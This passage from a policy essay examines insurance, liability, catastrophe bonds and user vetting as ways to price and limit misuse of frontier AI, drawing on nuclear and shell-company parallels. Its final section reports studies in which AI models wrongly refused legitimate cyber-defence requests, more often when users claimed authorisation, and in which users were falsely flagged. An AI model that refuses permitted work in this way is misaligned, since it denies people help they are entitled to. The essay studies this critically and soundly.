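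If the pool's figures describe one year and an insurer covers the developer in full, the insurer expects to pay $500 million in claims and needs at least that much in premiums. It also has to survive bad years. The chance that five or more of the twenty succeed is about one in 400, so an insurer willing to fail one year in 400 needs enough money for four attacks, or $2 billion. The $500 million in premiums covers part of that, and investors supply the other $1.5 billion. If they want 10% a year for risking it, the capital charge is $150 million. Another $50 million for expenses brings the total premium to $700 million, or $7,000 per applicant.

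Insurers rarely offer unlimited cover. If the policy pays at most $100 million per attack, expected claims fall to $100 million, or $1,000 per applicant, and the premium doesn't reflect the other four fifths of the harm. A legally liable developer would have to pay the remaining $400 million itself, and victims would bear whatever it couldn't pay.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed formula for pricing insurance on AI agents. It multiplies the size of a loss by its probability and the amount of use, then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry, and the risk that one cause produces many claims. Finally, it divides by one minus the profit margin, so a 20% margin raises the premium by a quarter.

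The main difficulty for Trout and colleagues is getting the data to price the risk. By their account, the length of task that agents can finish alone is doubling about every four months, so records of past claims quickly go out of date. They suggest using tests instead. Deliberate attacks on a system can show how bad a failure might be, and trials under ordinary conditions can show how often failures happen. The model's provider could report how much each customer uses it. This approach seems sensible for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. But testing a model can't show how many of a developer's customers are criminals, and Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

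Like the flat $5,000 charge in the pool, a premium that ignores differences between customers makes the safe ones pay for the dangerous ones. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, measured this in a simulation of AI agents working for several kinds of customer. They used the premium

P = (1 + θ)E[L] + λ·CVaR₉₅(L),

where E[L] is the expected loss and CVaR₉₅(L) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses θ and λ, which set how much it adds for each. When everyone who used the same product paid the same price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000. Prices based on records of what each agent did, and for whom, cut the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569. The simulated losses come from rules that the researchers wrote, so the improvement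 is weak evidence about real claims.

Correlated losses make the capital charge much larger. Insurers normally need less capital per customer as they grow, because some customers' good years offset others' bad ones. But suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a flaw in a shared AI model costs every policyholder $1 million, and that nobody loses anything otherwise. The expected loss is $20,000 per policyholder. The standard deviation of the average loss is $140,000, seven times the expected loss, and adding policyholders doesn't reduce it.

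### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can pass hurricane risk to investors by issuing catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in an online magazine, proposes the same for AI developers. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, and investors fund it by buying the bond. The entity keeps the money in safe assets while the developer pays the investors a yearly sum, called the coupon. If a specified kind of disaster happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it.

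The developer pays the coupon, and investors set it by deciding what rate they will accept. The proposal adds a surcharge tied to a new index of each developer's safety, based on independent audits, so that safer companies would pay less. It assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund a year. Investors want extra return for a risk they understand poorly, so the proposal adds four to six times the expected loss, for a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

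That fund would pay for at most one of the pool's $500 million attacks. The safety incentive also looks small. If a developer with $100 million of cover improved its score enough to cut its coupon from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year. Leading labs already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, according to the proposal. The fund and the saving would both grow if governments made large bonds a condition of a licence, which the proposal suggests they could do.

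The bond also has to specify what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold, allows quick payment, but someone has to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. The bond could pay out when losses across the industry pass a set total, although careful developers would then share the costs of careless ones. Misuse is especially hard to handle because attackers hide their methods, and the best evidence that a model helped them may be in the developer's own logs.

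Leung and colleagues, who compared six ways of covering losses from the failure of a widely used AI model, expect catastrophe bonds to arrive fifth, ahead of only a government guarantee. They see no trigger that insurers and investors would both accept. AI Frontiers points out that a serious AI disaster would probably also push down the price of AI shares, so investors would lose money on the bonds and the shares at once. They could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. The proposal also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the risk is higher than developers assume. It could equally mean that investors did not know how to judge the risk.

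### How insurers might reduce harm

Insurance creates moral hazard, but Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it can still reduce harm if the insured company's incentives were already poor. Poor incentives leave room for improvement, and how the insurance works determines how much of that improvement insurers achieve.

Frontier AI has several potential sources of market failure. Companies are racing for market share. Each pays for its own safety research while rivals get much of the benefit, and one company's disaster would damage the reputation of all of them. Founders tend to be optimistic, and the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

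How much insurers achieve depends first on the size of the policyholder. An insurer puts more effort into one large customer than into thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. This weakens the case for insuring individual users of a dangerous capability, since insurers won't inspect a freelance bug hunter as closely as a nuclear plant.

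An insurer can start covering small, frequent losses at little expense and learn the risk from claims. But it has to study a rare disaster beforehand, because one might bankrupt it. Trout therefore thinks insurance is most promising for rare, very large accidents that hurt people outside the company. Customers already punish a company for a bad product by taking their business elsewhere, but outsiders hurt by its accidents can't.

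He expects the best results from specialist insurers, especially mutuals, which their policyholders own. He also favours a market with few insurers, because when there are many, one can pay to make a customer safer and a rival can then offer that customer a lower premium.

Trout therefore describes two versions of compulsory insurance, one bad and one better. In the bad version, many companies have to buy policies of about $100 million, and insurers may exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would meet the requirement through a "captive", an insurance company they own, and little would change. The better version covers only a few frontier developers and only certain catastrophic risks. It requires policy limits of about $2 billion or more and doesn't allow captives.

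The obvious objection to the better version is that nobody may sell the insurance. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Insurers probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, with the government threatening to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers don't, much as happened with nuclear power.

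Insurers would have to get the price roughly right, and their record with cyberattacks gives some grounds for hope. The NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums that year. Trout concludes that they price total risk well, even if they can't tell one company's risk from another's. He notes that this is partly because their policies exclude or cap many catastrophes, which his mandate would force them to cover.

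Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. Trout replies that insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack certain safeguards, as cyber insurers do with companies that don't use multi-factor authentication. Insurers can also offer discounts. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security.

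These replies suggest that much of the benefit comes from conditions attached to the policy. Xu and colleagues found similar evidence in 1,000 real records of coding agents at work. Stepping in before risky actions reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, while an accurate premium without such controls only changed who paid. A later section examines whether real insurers make their customers more careful.

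The argument also fits accidents better than misuse. Trout says that insurance can only hope to reduce accidents, and that "insurers will never replace the police". But the mandate he proposes would cover developers, not attackers, and would forbid insurers to exclude chemical, biological and nuclear harms or the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer that covered those harms would have good reason to ask how the developer vets its users. Trout still expects insurers to have more trouble pricing misuse, because criminals change their methods.

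Many of the people who make this case work in the insurance business. Trout joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance and standards for AI agents, after finishing the research for his article, which AIUC did not fund. He is the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. His co-authors include Weil, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and people from AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and Moody's Analytics. The paper includes AIUC's own estimate that poor insurance could cost the United States $200 billion of economic output over a decade.

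*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist, is the shortest statement of the case. They argue that small AI vendors need insurance to win contracts from large companies, and need safeguards to get insurance. They also describe how Microsoft promised in 2023 to cover customers against copyright claims over its AI tools, and within months OpenAI and Adobe were offering similar protection. These customers wanted the protection and could refuse to buy without it. Victims of a cyberattack can't put that pressure on the developer because they aren't its customers, so the case for pricing misuse risk rests on compulsory cover.

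### What AI insurance covers now

Leung and colleagues give the best picture of the current market. In May 2026 they compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusion clauses. For each of the 1,430 combinations, they recorded whether the insurer said it covered the threat, excluded it, or left the matter unclear.

| Insurer's public position | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Claims to cover the threat | 243 |
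| Unclear, so a claim would depend on the wording | 127 |
| Excludes the threat | 91 |
| No position found | 969 |

The figure of 243 comes from public material, mostly marketing. No contracts were examined, so it is an upper limit on what insurers might pay for.

Several insurance products claim to cover false answers from a model, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information, and model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy. Coverage for much else is unclear, including employees' use of AI tools without permission. Some insurers are instead excluding AI risks. One W. R. Berkley exclusion rules out 39 of the 55 threats, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

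Insurance cover does not match the harms that people report. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, Leung and colleagues found none caused by model drift, which seven products are marketed as covering. Deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate somebody's face or voice, was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products were marketed as covering it.

Their list of threats does not include biological harm. It includes criminal uses of AI such as deepfake fraud and phishing, but insurance for these mostly protects the victim. For example, the insurer Coalition helps companies respond to deepfakes. The premium then depends on how vulnerable the victim is, and it gives the developer whose model the criminal used no reason to change anything.

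No publicly available insurance product covers losses that hit many policyholders at once because they depend on the same AI model. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of business use, so one way around a single provider's safeguards could hurt a large share of an insurer's customers in the same week.

The available cover is also small. AIUC advertises up to $50 million and its competitor Armilla up to $25 million, while one attack in the pool would cause a loss of $500 million. According to Trout, insurers have balked at covering the multibillion-dollar lawsuits that OpenAI and Anthropic already face, so even the richest startups can't buy enough cover for harms far smaller than a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues think policies for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They expect governments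 to provide most of the money for biological attacks and the collapse of critical infrastructure.

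## The case for combining the two

Pricing risk does little to stop an attacker who has no money, and if an attacker gets past access controls, those controls do nothing for the victims. Supporters of a combined regime would therefore have the provider refuse access where a single user could cause a catastrophe, and have somebody, most plausibly the developer, pay for the risk that remains. Shavell favoured a similar combination for accidents, using both safety rules and liability.

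For a capability that could help somebody start a pandemic, the developer would admit only a few vetted laboratories, since no company could pay for the harm. For most security work, the developer would admit applicants who pass a check, and it would bear the losses caused by anyone it admitted by mistake. Some cases in between are harder to place, such as an attack on a power grid, where only the richest developers could pay for the damage.

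### Insurers turn people away too

Insurance is the usual model for pricing risk, but insurers also refuse some applicants. An insurer that suspects a warehouse owner of planning to burn the building down for the payout declines to cover him rather than charging a higher premium. An AI provider that suspects an applicant of planning extortion is in much the same position.

Insurers also set conditions. Trout describes how cyber insurers assess a client's security before offering coverage and now scan policyholders' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples from AI. AIUC covers only firms certified against its own standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. Munich Re insures the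 performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself.

For now, many insurers prefer not to cover AI at all. By CSIS's count, more than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

### How a price on the developer becomes a gate for users

Making the developer pay for harm complements the gate by giving the developer a reason to build one. In the invented pool of 100,000 applicants, with $500 million of expected harm, a check that stopped eighteen of the twenty malicious applicants would remove nine tenths of the harm, or $450 million. A developer that bears the whole loss would spend up to $450 million on that check, including the cost of running it and the profit lost on customers it drives away.

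The real cost would probably be far lower. If reviewing documents costs $200 per applicant, the developer spends $20 million on 100,000 applicants. If the check turns away 5,000 honest applicants who would each have brought in $2,000 of profit, the developer loses another $10 million. The check then costs $30 million and saves fifteen times as much, so the developer adopts it without being ordered to.

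If the developer bears only 2% of the harm, perhaps because victims can rarely show which model an attacker used, its expected loss is $10 million. The gate would save it only $9 million, so it does not build one. With these numbers, the gate pays for itself only if the developer bears more than a fifteenth of the harm.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restricted risky users' access without anyone charging them for the damage those users might do. Reputation, fear of regulation and concern for the public evidently give developers some reason to do this already, so a price would matter most for a developer that cares less about those things.

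The gate also lowers the charge needed to cover the remaining risk. About 95,000 honest applicants and two malicious ones pass the check, and their combined expected harm is $50 million. Covering that harm would take roughly $530 from each user, down from $5,000 with no gate, and the student who hunts bugs in the evenings might be able to afford that.

However, the developer would pay for all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit. If a check costs $200 and the student would bring in $50 of profit, the developer will turn the student away without checking, even though access might be worth thousands of dollars to the student and more to the people whose software gets fixed. Charging the developer for harm can therefore lead it to exclude too many users. Letting applicants pay for their own checks would help, and this may be the best use of a charge on users.

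A fully insured developer that pays a flat premium saves nothing by checking its customers. The insurer would save the $450 million instead, so it has reason to make the gate a condition of cover or to cut the premium for developers that have one. To do this, it needs to know how well a developer checks applicants, but not which applicants are criminals.

### Drivers need a licence and insurance

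Car insurance, the earlier example of pricing, has always been combined with exclusion. A state tests people before it lets them drive and can take away their licence, for example if they keep driving drunk. It also requires licensed drivers to buy insurance, at premiums that vary with their risk. Massachusetts introduced compulsory insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS.

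The division between licensing and insurance carries over well to AI. Licensing excludes people who should not drive at any premium, and premiums reflect differences in risk among the rest. Other features of the driving system fit AI badly. A driving test measures skill, and a skilled attacker would easily pass the equivalent test. Insurers learn from millions of crashes a year, each of modest size, and no comparable record exists for AI misuse. Drivers also hold their own insurance, which would not work for malicious users, so for AI the user should hold the licence and the developer should hold the insurance.

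### How US nuclear power does it

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor, and the Code of Federal Regulations makes proof that the company can pay for an accident a condition of the licence.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides compensation for nuclear accidents in layers. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the current figures. The owners of each site buy $500 million of private liability insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more, every owner in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer can raise about $15 billion. Beyond that, Congress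 has committed to deciding whether victims need more relief. In exchange, the Act caps what the owners owe.

CRS (2025), the research service of the US Congress, describes the second layer as self-insurance by the industry. Owners pay into it only after an accident, but each could then owe up to $158 million per reactor, so each has a financial stake in how well its competitors run theirs.

That shared interest became much stronger after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The accident cost the insurers about $71 million, roughly half the private cover then available. Within the year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

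The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for offshore drilling. Teams of about twenty people, many on loan from other plants, spent two weeks at each site every two years, and INPO gave the site a grade from 1 to 5. Its president then read every grade aloud to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, where anyone with a 4 had to explain it. A 5 meant a shutdown. In its first fifteen years INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

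INPO membership is formally voluntary, yet all 22 organisations licensed to run or build commercial reactors belong. Part of INPO's leverage comes from insurance. NRC rules require at least $1.06 billion of cover for cleaning up each site, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, sells it. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), NEIL's members have told INPO to share their inspection reports with NEIL, which checks them for problems that could affect a member's insurability. INPO's findings also affect premiums. A utility that defied INPO could, in principle, lose insurance that the NRC requires.

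The insurers seem to have judged the risk well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor. The government's latest estimate had been one in 20,000 years, but later accident data fitted the insurers' figure better. Serious incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, though it is hard to say how much insurers contributed, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

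### What carries over to AI misuse

Some of this fits frontier AI closely. Few companies build the most capable models, outsiders would suffer most of the harm, and a disaster at one company would damage all the others. An inspector could also learn a good deal about an AI company by reading its access rules and logs and sending fake applicants to test its screening.

But thieves can copy a model's files, and a developer that publishes those files no longer controls who uses the model or how. INPO's inspectors have no comparable problem, because a reactor stays where it is.

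Reactors can fail by accident, whereas attackers look for weaknesses that inspectors missed. A few years without an incident would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for an AI developer than for a power plant. The difference matters less for who pays, because insurers can cover crimes that the policyholder didn't commit. Price-Anderson cover, for example, extends to theft or sabotage while nuclear fuel is in transit.

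It is usually clear when a reactor has released radiation, but it may be very unclear whether an AI model caused a break-in. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover.

A small group of operators is easier to inspect, but each must cover a larger share of any loss. The operators of 95 nuclear reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, but five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount. Even $15 billion would cover only about a thousandth of what the coronavirus pandemic may have cost the United States. That is the best reason to refuse access to the most dangerous capabilities instead of insuring them.

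Copying the liability cap would also weaken the incentive to vet users. If the law limited the developer's liability in the pool to $100 million per attack, the value of the check to the developer would fall from $450 million to $90 million.

### Proposals for AI

Trout's narrow version of compulsory insurance borrows heavily from nuclear power. It would work somewhat like a licence, since frontier developers could not legally operate without it. He favours a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Engineers from AI companies could work there on loan, as nuclear staff do at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the law could require the insurer to look for new threats. In their later blueprint, Trout and colleagues add catastrophe bonds and special liability rules for the largest losses.

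Trout's plan leaves unclear how far the insurer could refuse a developer. He does not want a lack of insurance to halt AI development, and his fallback is the compulsory joint pool. A pool that must offer cover can raise its price and set conditions, but it gives up much of an underwriter's power to refuse.

CSIS proposes a layered federal backstop, using figures that Trout and colleagues sketched:

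| Layer | US nuclear power | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | $500 million of private insurance per site | About $500 million, borne privately |
| Second | About $15 billion, from all reactor owners after an accident | A pool in the low tens of billions, funded by the industry |
| Third | Congress decides on further relief | Federal government |

The government would prepare the backstop in stages, starting with a database of AI incidents, because nobody can yet calculate how large the backstop should be or how often it would pay. CSIS also wants the law to define in advance which events would qualify for it. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion until 2024, largely about whether a war exclusion applied.

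The report's other main proposal is to license independent verifiers, private bodies that would check AI systems against published standards and whose findings insurers could rely on. Connecticut will be able to license up to five of them in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and a deployment's verification will carry some weight as evidence in a lawsuit. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by requiring developers that build cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier, which would assess their safety framework every six months. These reviews could cover how developers vet their users, although the bill's supporters have not presented it mainly as a remedy for misuse.

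Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped around for lenient credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the rating agencies had no supervisor, while verifiers would need a public licence, and that an insurer relying on a verifier would still have its own money at stake. The second reply is stronger, because licensing can't stop verifiers from competing to be the easiest to please, even if it bars them from owning shares in their clients. Fathom, the non-profit that devised the verifier model, funded the CSIS research.

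### Double costs, unelected gatekeepers and weaker rules

The most obvious objection is that everyone pays twice, once for the inspection and once for the insurance. Jack Devanney, a blogger critical of INPO, complains that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability premium. He is right, since INPO's budget of about $110 million comes to $1.2 million for each of the 94 operating reactors, and the average premium for a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million.

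Using both a gate and a charge is worth the cost when the expected harm is large. In the pool, a $30 million gate leaves $50 million of expected harm, for a total of $80 million, compared with $500 million without the gate. If the expected harm without a gate were only $20 million, the same gate would cost more than it saved, and a charge alone would be better. A combined regime therefore makes sense for a short list of capabilities and would be wasteful for the rest. Even for those on the list, a fixed cost like this is easier for Google to bear than for a small developer.

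The second objection is to the power insurers would hold. When the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, they stopped most of that trade without boarding a ship. An insurer could, on its own initiative, have a similar effect on an AI developer by refusing to cover it. CSIS concedes that insurers are not democratically accountable and that state regulators mostly check their solvency, not which risks they accept. It replies that legislation on fast-moving technology usually comes too late or not at all.

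A mutual makes this worse in one respect, because its owners would be judging their competitors. Devanney argues that the big utilities control INPO and have little interest in welcoming newcomers. A mutual run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would set terms for developers hoping to undercut them. Trout answers that American antitrust law would forbid the mutual from excluding a developer arbitrarily. That rules out an outright boycott, but a newcomer charged an inflated premium would have to prove that it was inflated, and INPO-style confidentiality would hide its rivals' grades.

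The third objection is that private oversight gives governments an excuse to do less. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill recalled that in 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission considered INPO a success, but as a supplement to a strong regulator.

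*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that private regulation can support public rules, though it accepts that it could also crowd them out. Insurers have sometimes developed a safety standard and then lobbied the government to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags. The threat of regulation also keeps private inspectors honest.

Recent news from the nuclear industry is less reassuring. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported that the NRC's chair had justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The White House had already told the agency to cut back its oversight, so INPO may have been more a justification for the cuts than the reason for them. Only one of nine companies in a government pilot scheme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others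 said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know what the NRC would require.

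## Can a gate tell dangerous users from safe ones?

A combined regime still needs a check that can find a few attackers among many honest applicants. The check in the last example was assumed to stop eighteen of the twenty attackers in the pool. The value of a real gate depends on how close it comes to that rate and on how many honest people it turns away by mistake.

### The arithmetic of rare offenders

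Suppose a check catches 90% of would-be attackers and wrongly refuses 2% of everyone else, compared with 5% in the last example. It turns away 18 attackers and about 2,000 honest people, and leaves $50 million of expected harm.

The check is right about 98% of the time, but fewer than one in a hundred of the people it refuses are attackers. Attackers are so rare that 2% of the honest applicants outnumber all of them by a hundred to one. For half of its refusals to be correct, the check could wrongly refuse only 18 honest applicants, or about one in 5,600 of them.

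The check may still be worth having. It prevents $450 million of expected harm and wrongly refuses 2,000 people, which comes to $225,000 of harm prevented per wrongful refusal. Few applicants would lose that much by going without the capability. A check that caught only half of the attackers, with the same 2% error rate, would turn away ten of them and still prevent $250 million of expected harm, or $125,000 per wrongful refusal. With these numbers, even a mediocre check is worthwhile because each attacker is so dangerous.

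The comparison looks worse once it includes the work the refused people would have done. Eighteen attackers with a 5% chance of success each would cause 0.9 successful attacks on average. If the 2,000 honest people would together have fixed the flaw behind one such attack, the better check does no good on balance. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where Glasswing partners found thousands of serious flaws, although very few flaws could lead to a $500 million loss.

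The result also depends on how many attackers are in the pool, which nobody knows. If there were two instead of twenty, the 90% check would still refuse about 2,000 honest people but would prevent only $45 million of harm, or $22,500 per honest person refused. A provider can't easily count the attackers it let in, because they look like everyone else until they attack. But it can send fake applicants to its own gate and see who gets through.

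### Who someone is and what they will do

An identity check confirms that a passport is genuine and belongs to the person holding it. Someone who has decided to extort a hospital will pass if they have a real passport and no criminal record. The check mostly stops people who need to stay anonymous, and it fails when an attacker borrows a verified person's account.

Evidence of past work is a better sign of intentions, since few extortionists have a client who will vouch for their security testing. But many honest beginners don't have one either. A provider that requires a reference will turn away more attackers and more legitimate users, and it has to guess which effect is larger.

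People's behavior after they gain access is better evidence of whether they are dangerous than anything on an application form. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes graded access, with identity checks, logging and revocation for the most capable systems, so that each use can be traced to an accountable party. But monitoring also works poorly when offenders are rare. After the 90% check, two attackers remain among about 98,000 users. A monitor that caught one of them and wrongly suspended 1% of the others would suspend 980 honest people to prevent $25 million of harm.

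A monitor should make far fewer mistakes than that, since it can detect when someone who claimed to be testing a network starts deleting its backups. A provider can also lift a wrongful suspension the next day. But it can't take back an answer it has already given, so revoking access works best when an attack needs many requests over days or weeks, as break-ins often do. It may achieve nothing when the user needed only one protocol.

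Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) gives some support to this view of cyberattacks. It describes groups that abused the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, and argues that AI adds more risk across the many stages of an attack than in writing exploits alone. Each stage gives a monitor another chance to detect the attacker. The report covers only cases that Anthropic noticed, so it can't show what share of attackers monitoring catches.

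### What happened when researchers tested other gates

Financial firms have had to check their customers for decades. One test of how well they do this involved shell companies, which have little or no business of their own and which criminals use to hide who owns money. International rules require that the authorities be able to find a company's real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the agents who set up and sell companies ask their customers for identification.

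Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether agents ask. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and what documents the agent would need. Some of the customers came from low-risk countries such as Norway or New Zealand. Others worked in government procurement and came from countries with a reputation for corruption, or worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and came from countries associated with terrorism. A further group offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so differences in the replies should reflect differences between the customers.

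Nearly half of the replies (48%) did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a photo ID, and 22% did not ask for any documents. The results outside the main American sample were:

| Invented customer | No ID required | Some ID required | Certified ID required | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
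| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offered extra money | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Agents offered an untraceable company to the customer who looked corrupt about as often as to the harmless one, and openly refused the corrupt-looking one less often. They were warier of the customer who looked like a terrorist, though one agent offered him anonymity "for an extra $25". That fee was a kind of price on risk, but it was not based on expected harm.

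The apparent terrorist was refused or ignored 68% of the time, and the low-risk customer 56% of the time. A gate with those rates would exclude about 14 attackers and 56,000 honest people from the hypothetical pool. The rates also overstate how well the agents screened for risk. Most of the agents who hadn't replied also ignored a harmless follow-up question from the researchers, so their silence was not a judgment about risk.

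Under priced access, a seller who earns more from risky customers may check them less. Agents who were offered extra money were less likely to demand certified ID, but they were also less likely to waive ID altogether, so the evidence that extra money weakens checks is mixed.

Supervision seems to have made more difference. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that a customer would have to approach more than 25 agents in offshore centres before one offered an untraceable company, against around 10 in rich OECD countries. Several countries that regulated their agents had near-perfect records. The United States did not license them, and only 10 of 1,722 American agents demanded certified ID. In Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, American agents offered a company without ID in response to 11.1%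 of approaches from low-risk customers, compared with 7.6% when the email claimed, falsely, that the tax authorities enforced the ID rule. Telling agents elsewhere about the international standard had no significant effect. These findings favour having outsiders test AI companies' gates, as inspectors test nuclear plants.

New rules on paper did much less. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, agents offered a company without ID in response to 10% of approaches, up from 8.7% a decade earlier. The share demanding certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of agents, and Findley and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, but the figures show no clear improvement.

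Banks are larger and much more heavily regulated than company agents, but they did no better at telling customers apart. In *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the researchers formed real shell companies with different risk profiles and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks barely distinguished, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The amount of business on offer made no difference either, which doesn't fit a simple theory in which banks weigh risk against profit. The researchers suggest that banks follow standard routines instead. An AI company that handles thousands of applications a week will also need routines, and could easily end up checking that every form is complete without learning much about the applicants.

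Banks sometimes drop a whole class of customers, such as money-transfer firms or charities working in war zones, instead of assessing each one. This is called *de-risking*. Banks do it when checking a customer costs more than the account earns, so the customers they drop tend to be small, foreign or hard to document, and are not necessarily dangerous.

Refusing a whole class of applicants can be wasteful. Suppose 5,000 applicants in the pool come from places where checking documents costs $2,000 each, and each would bring in $500 of profit. The provider refuses them all. If they are no more dangerous than other applicants, one of them is an attacker, and the refusals prevent $25 million of harm, or $5,000 per person. That is just the average risk in the pool, because the rule doesn't select for risk. The 90% check prevented 45 times as much harm for each honest person it refused. Some AI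 access rules already work by class, such as those limiting higher tiers to organisations. They make more sense where class membership tracks risk or the ability to keep an account secure.

Companies that make DNA to order face a choice closer to that of an AI provider. They verify customers and screen the requested sequences for dangerous ones, and some look at separate orders together to see what a customer is assembling. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of these defences, lists splitting orders into fragments and redesigning sequences with AI as ways around the screening. Attackers also split up their requests to chatbots. Customer verification helps in both cases because it lets the company link the pieces to a customer.

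### How often AI systems refuse the wrong people

Most evidence on wrongful refusal in AI concerns refusals of single requests, which matter less than refusing a person outright. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall, counting vague and evasive answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusals were most common for some of the most important work, such as making systems harder to attack, where the models refused 43.8% of requests.

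The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim from those prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%. Any attacker could type such a claim, so a model has good reason to ignore it, but holding it against the user is perverse. The finding strengthens the case for a gate that records authorisation in the account, where a prompt can't change it. Newer models may well behave differently.

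Wrongly flagged requests can also lead to restrictions on the people who make them. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding tool sent requests that looked like suspicious cyber activity to a weaker model. After repeated flags, it sent all of the user's requests there until the user cleared the flags through Trusted Access or the restriction ended. Users had reported dozens of false alarms. Frequent users are especially exposed to false flags. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of requests, someone who makes 200 has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

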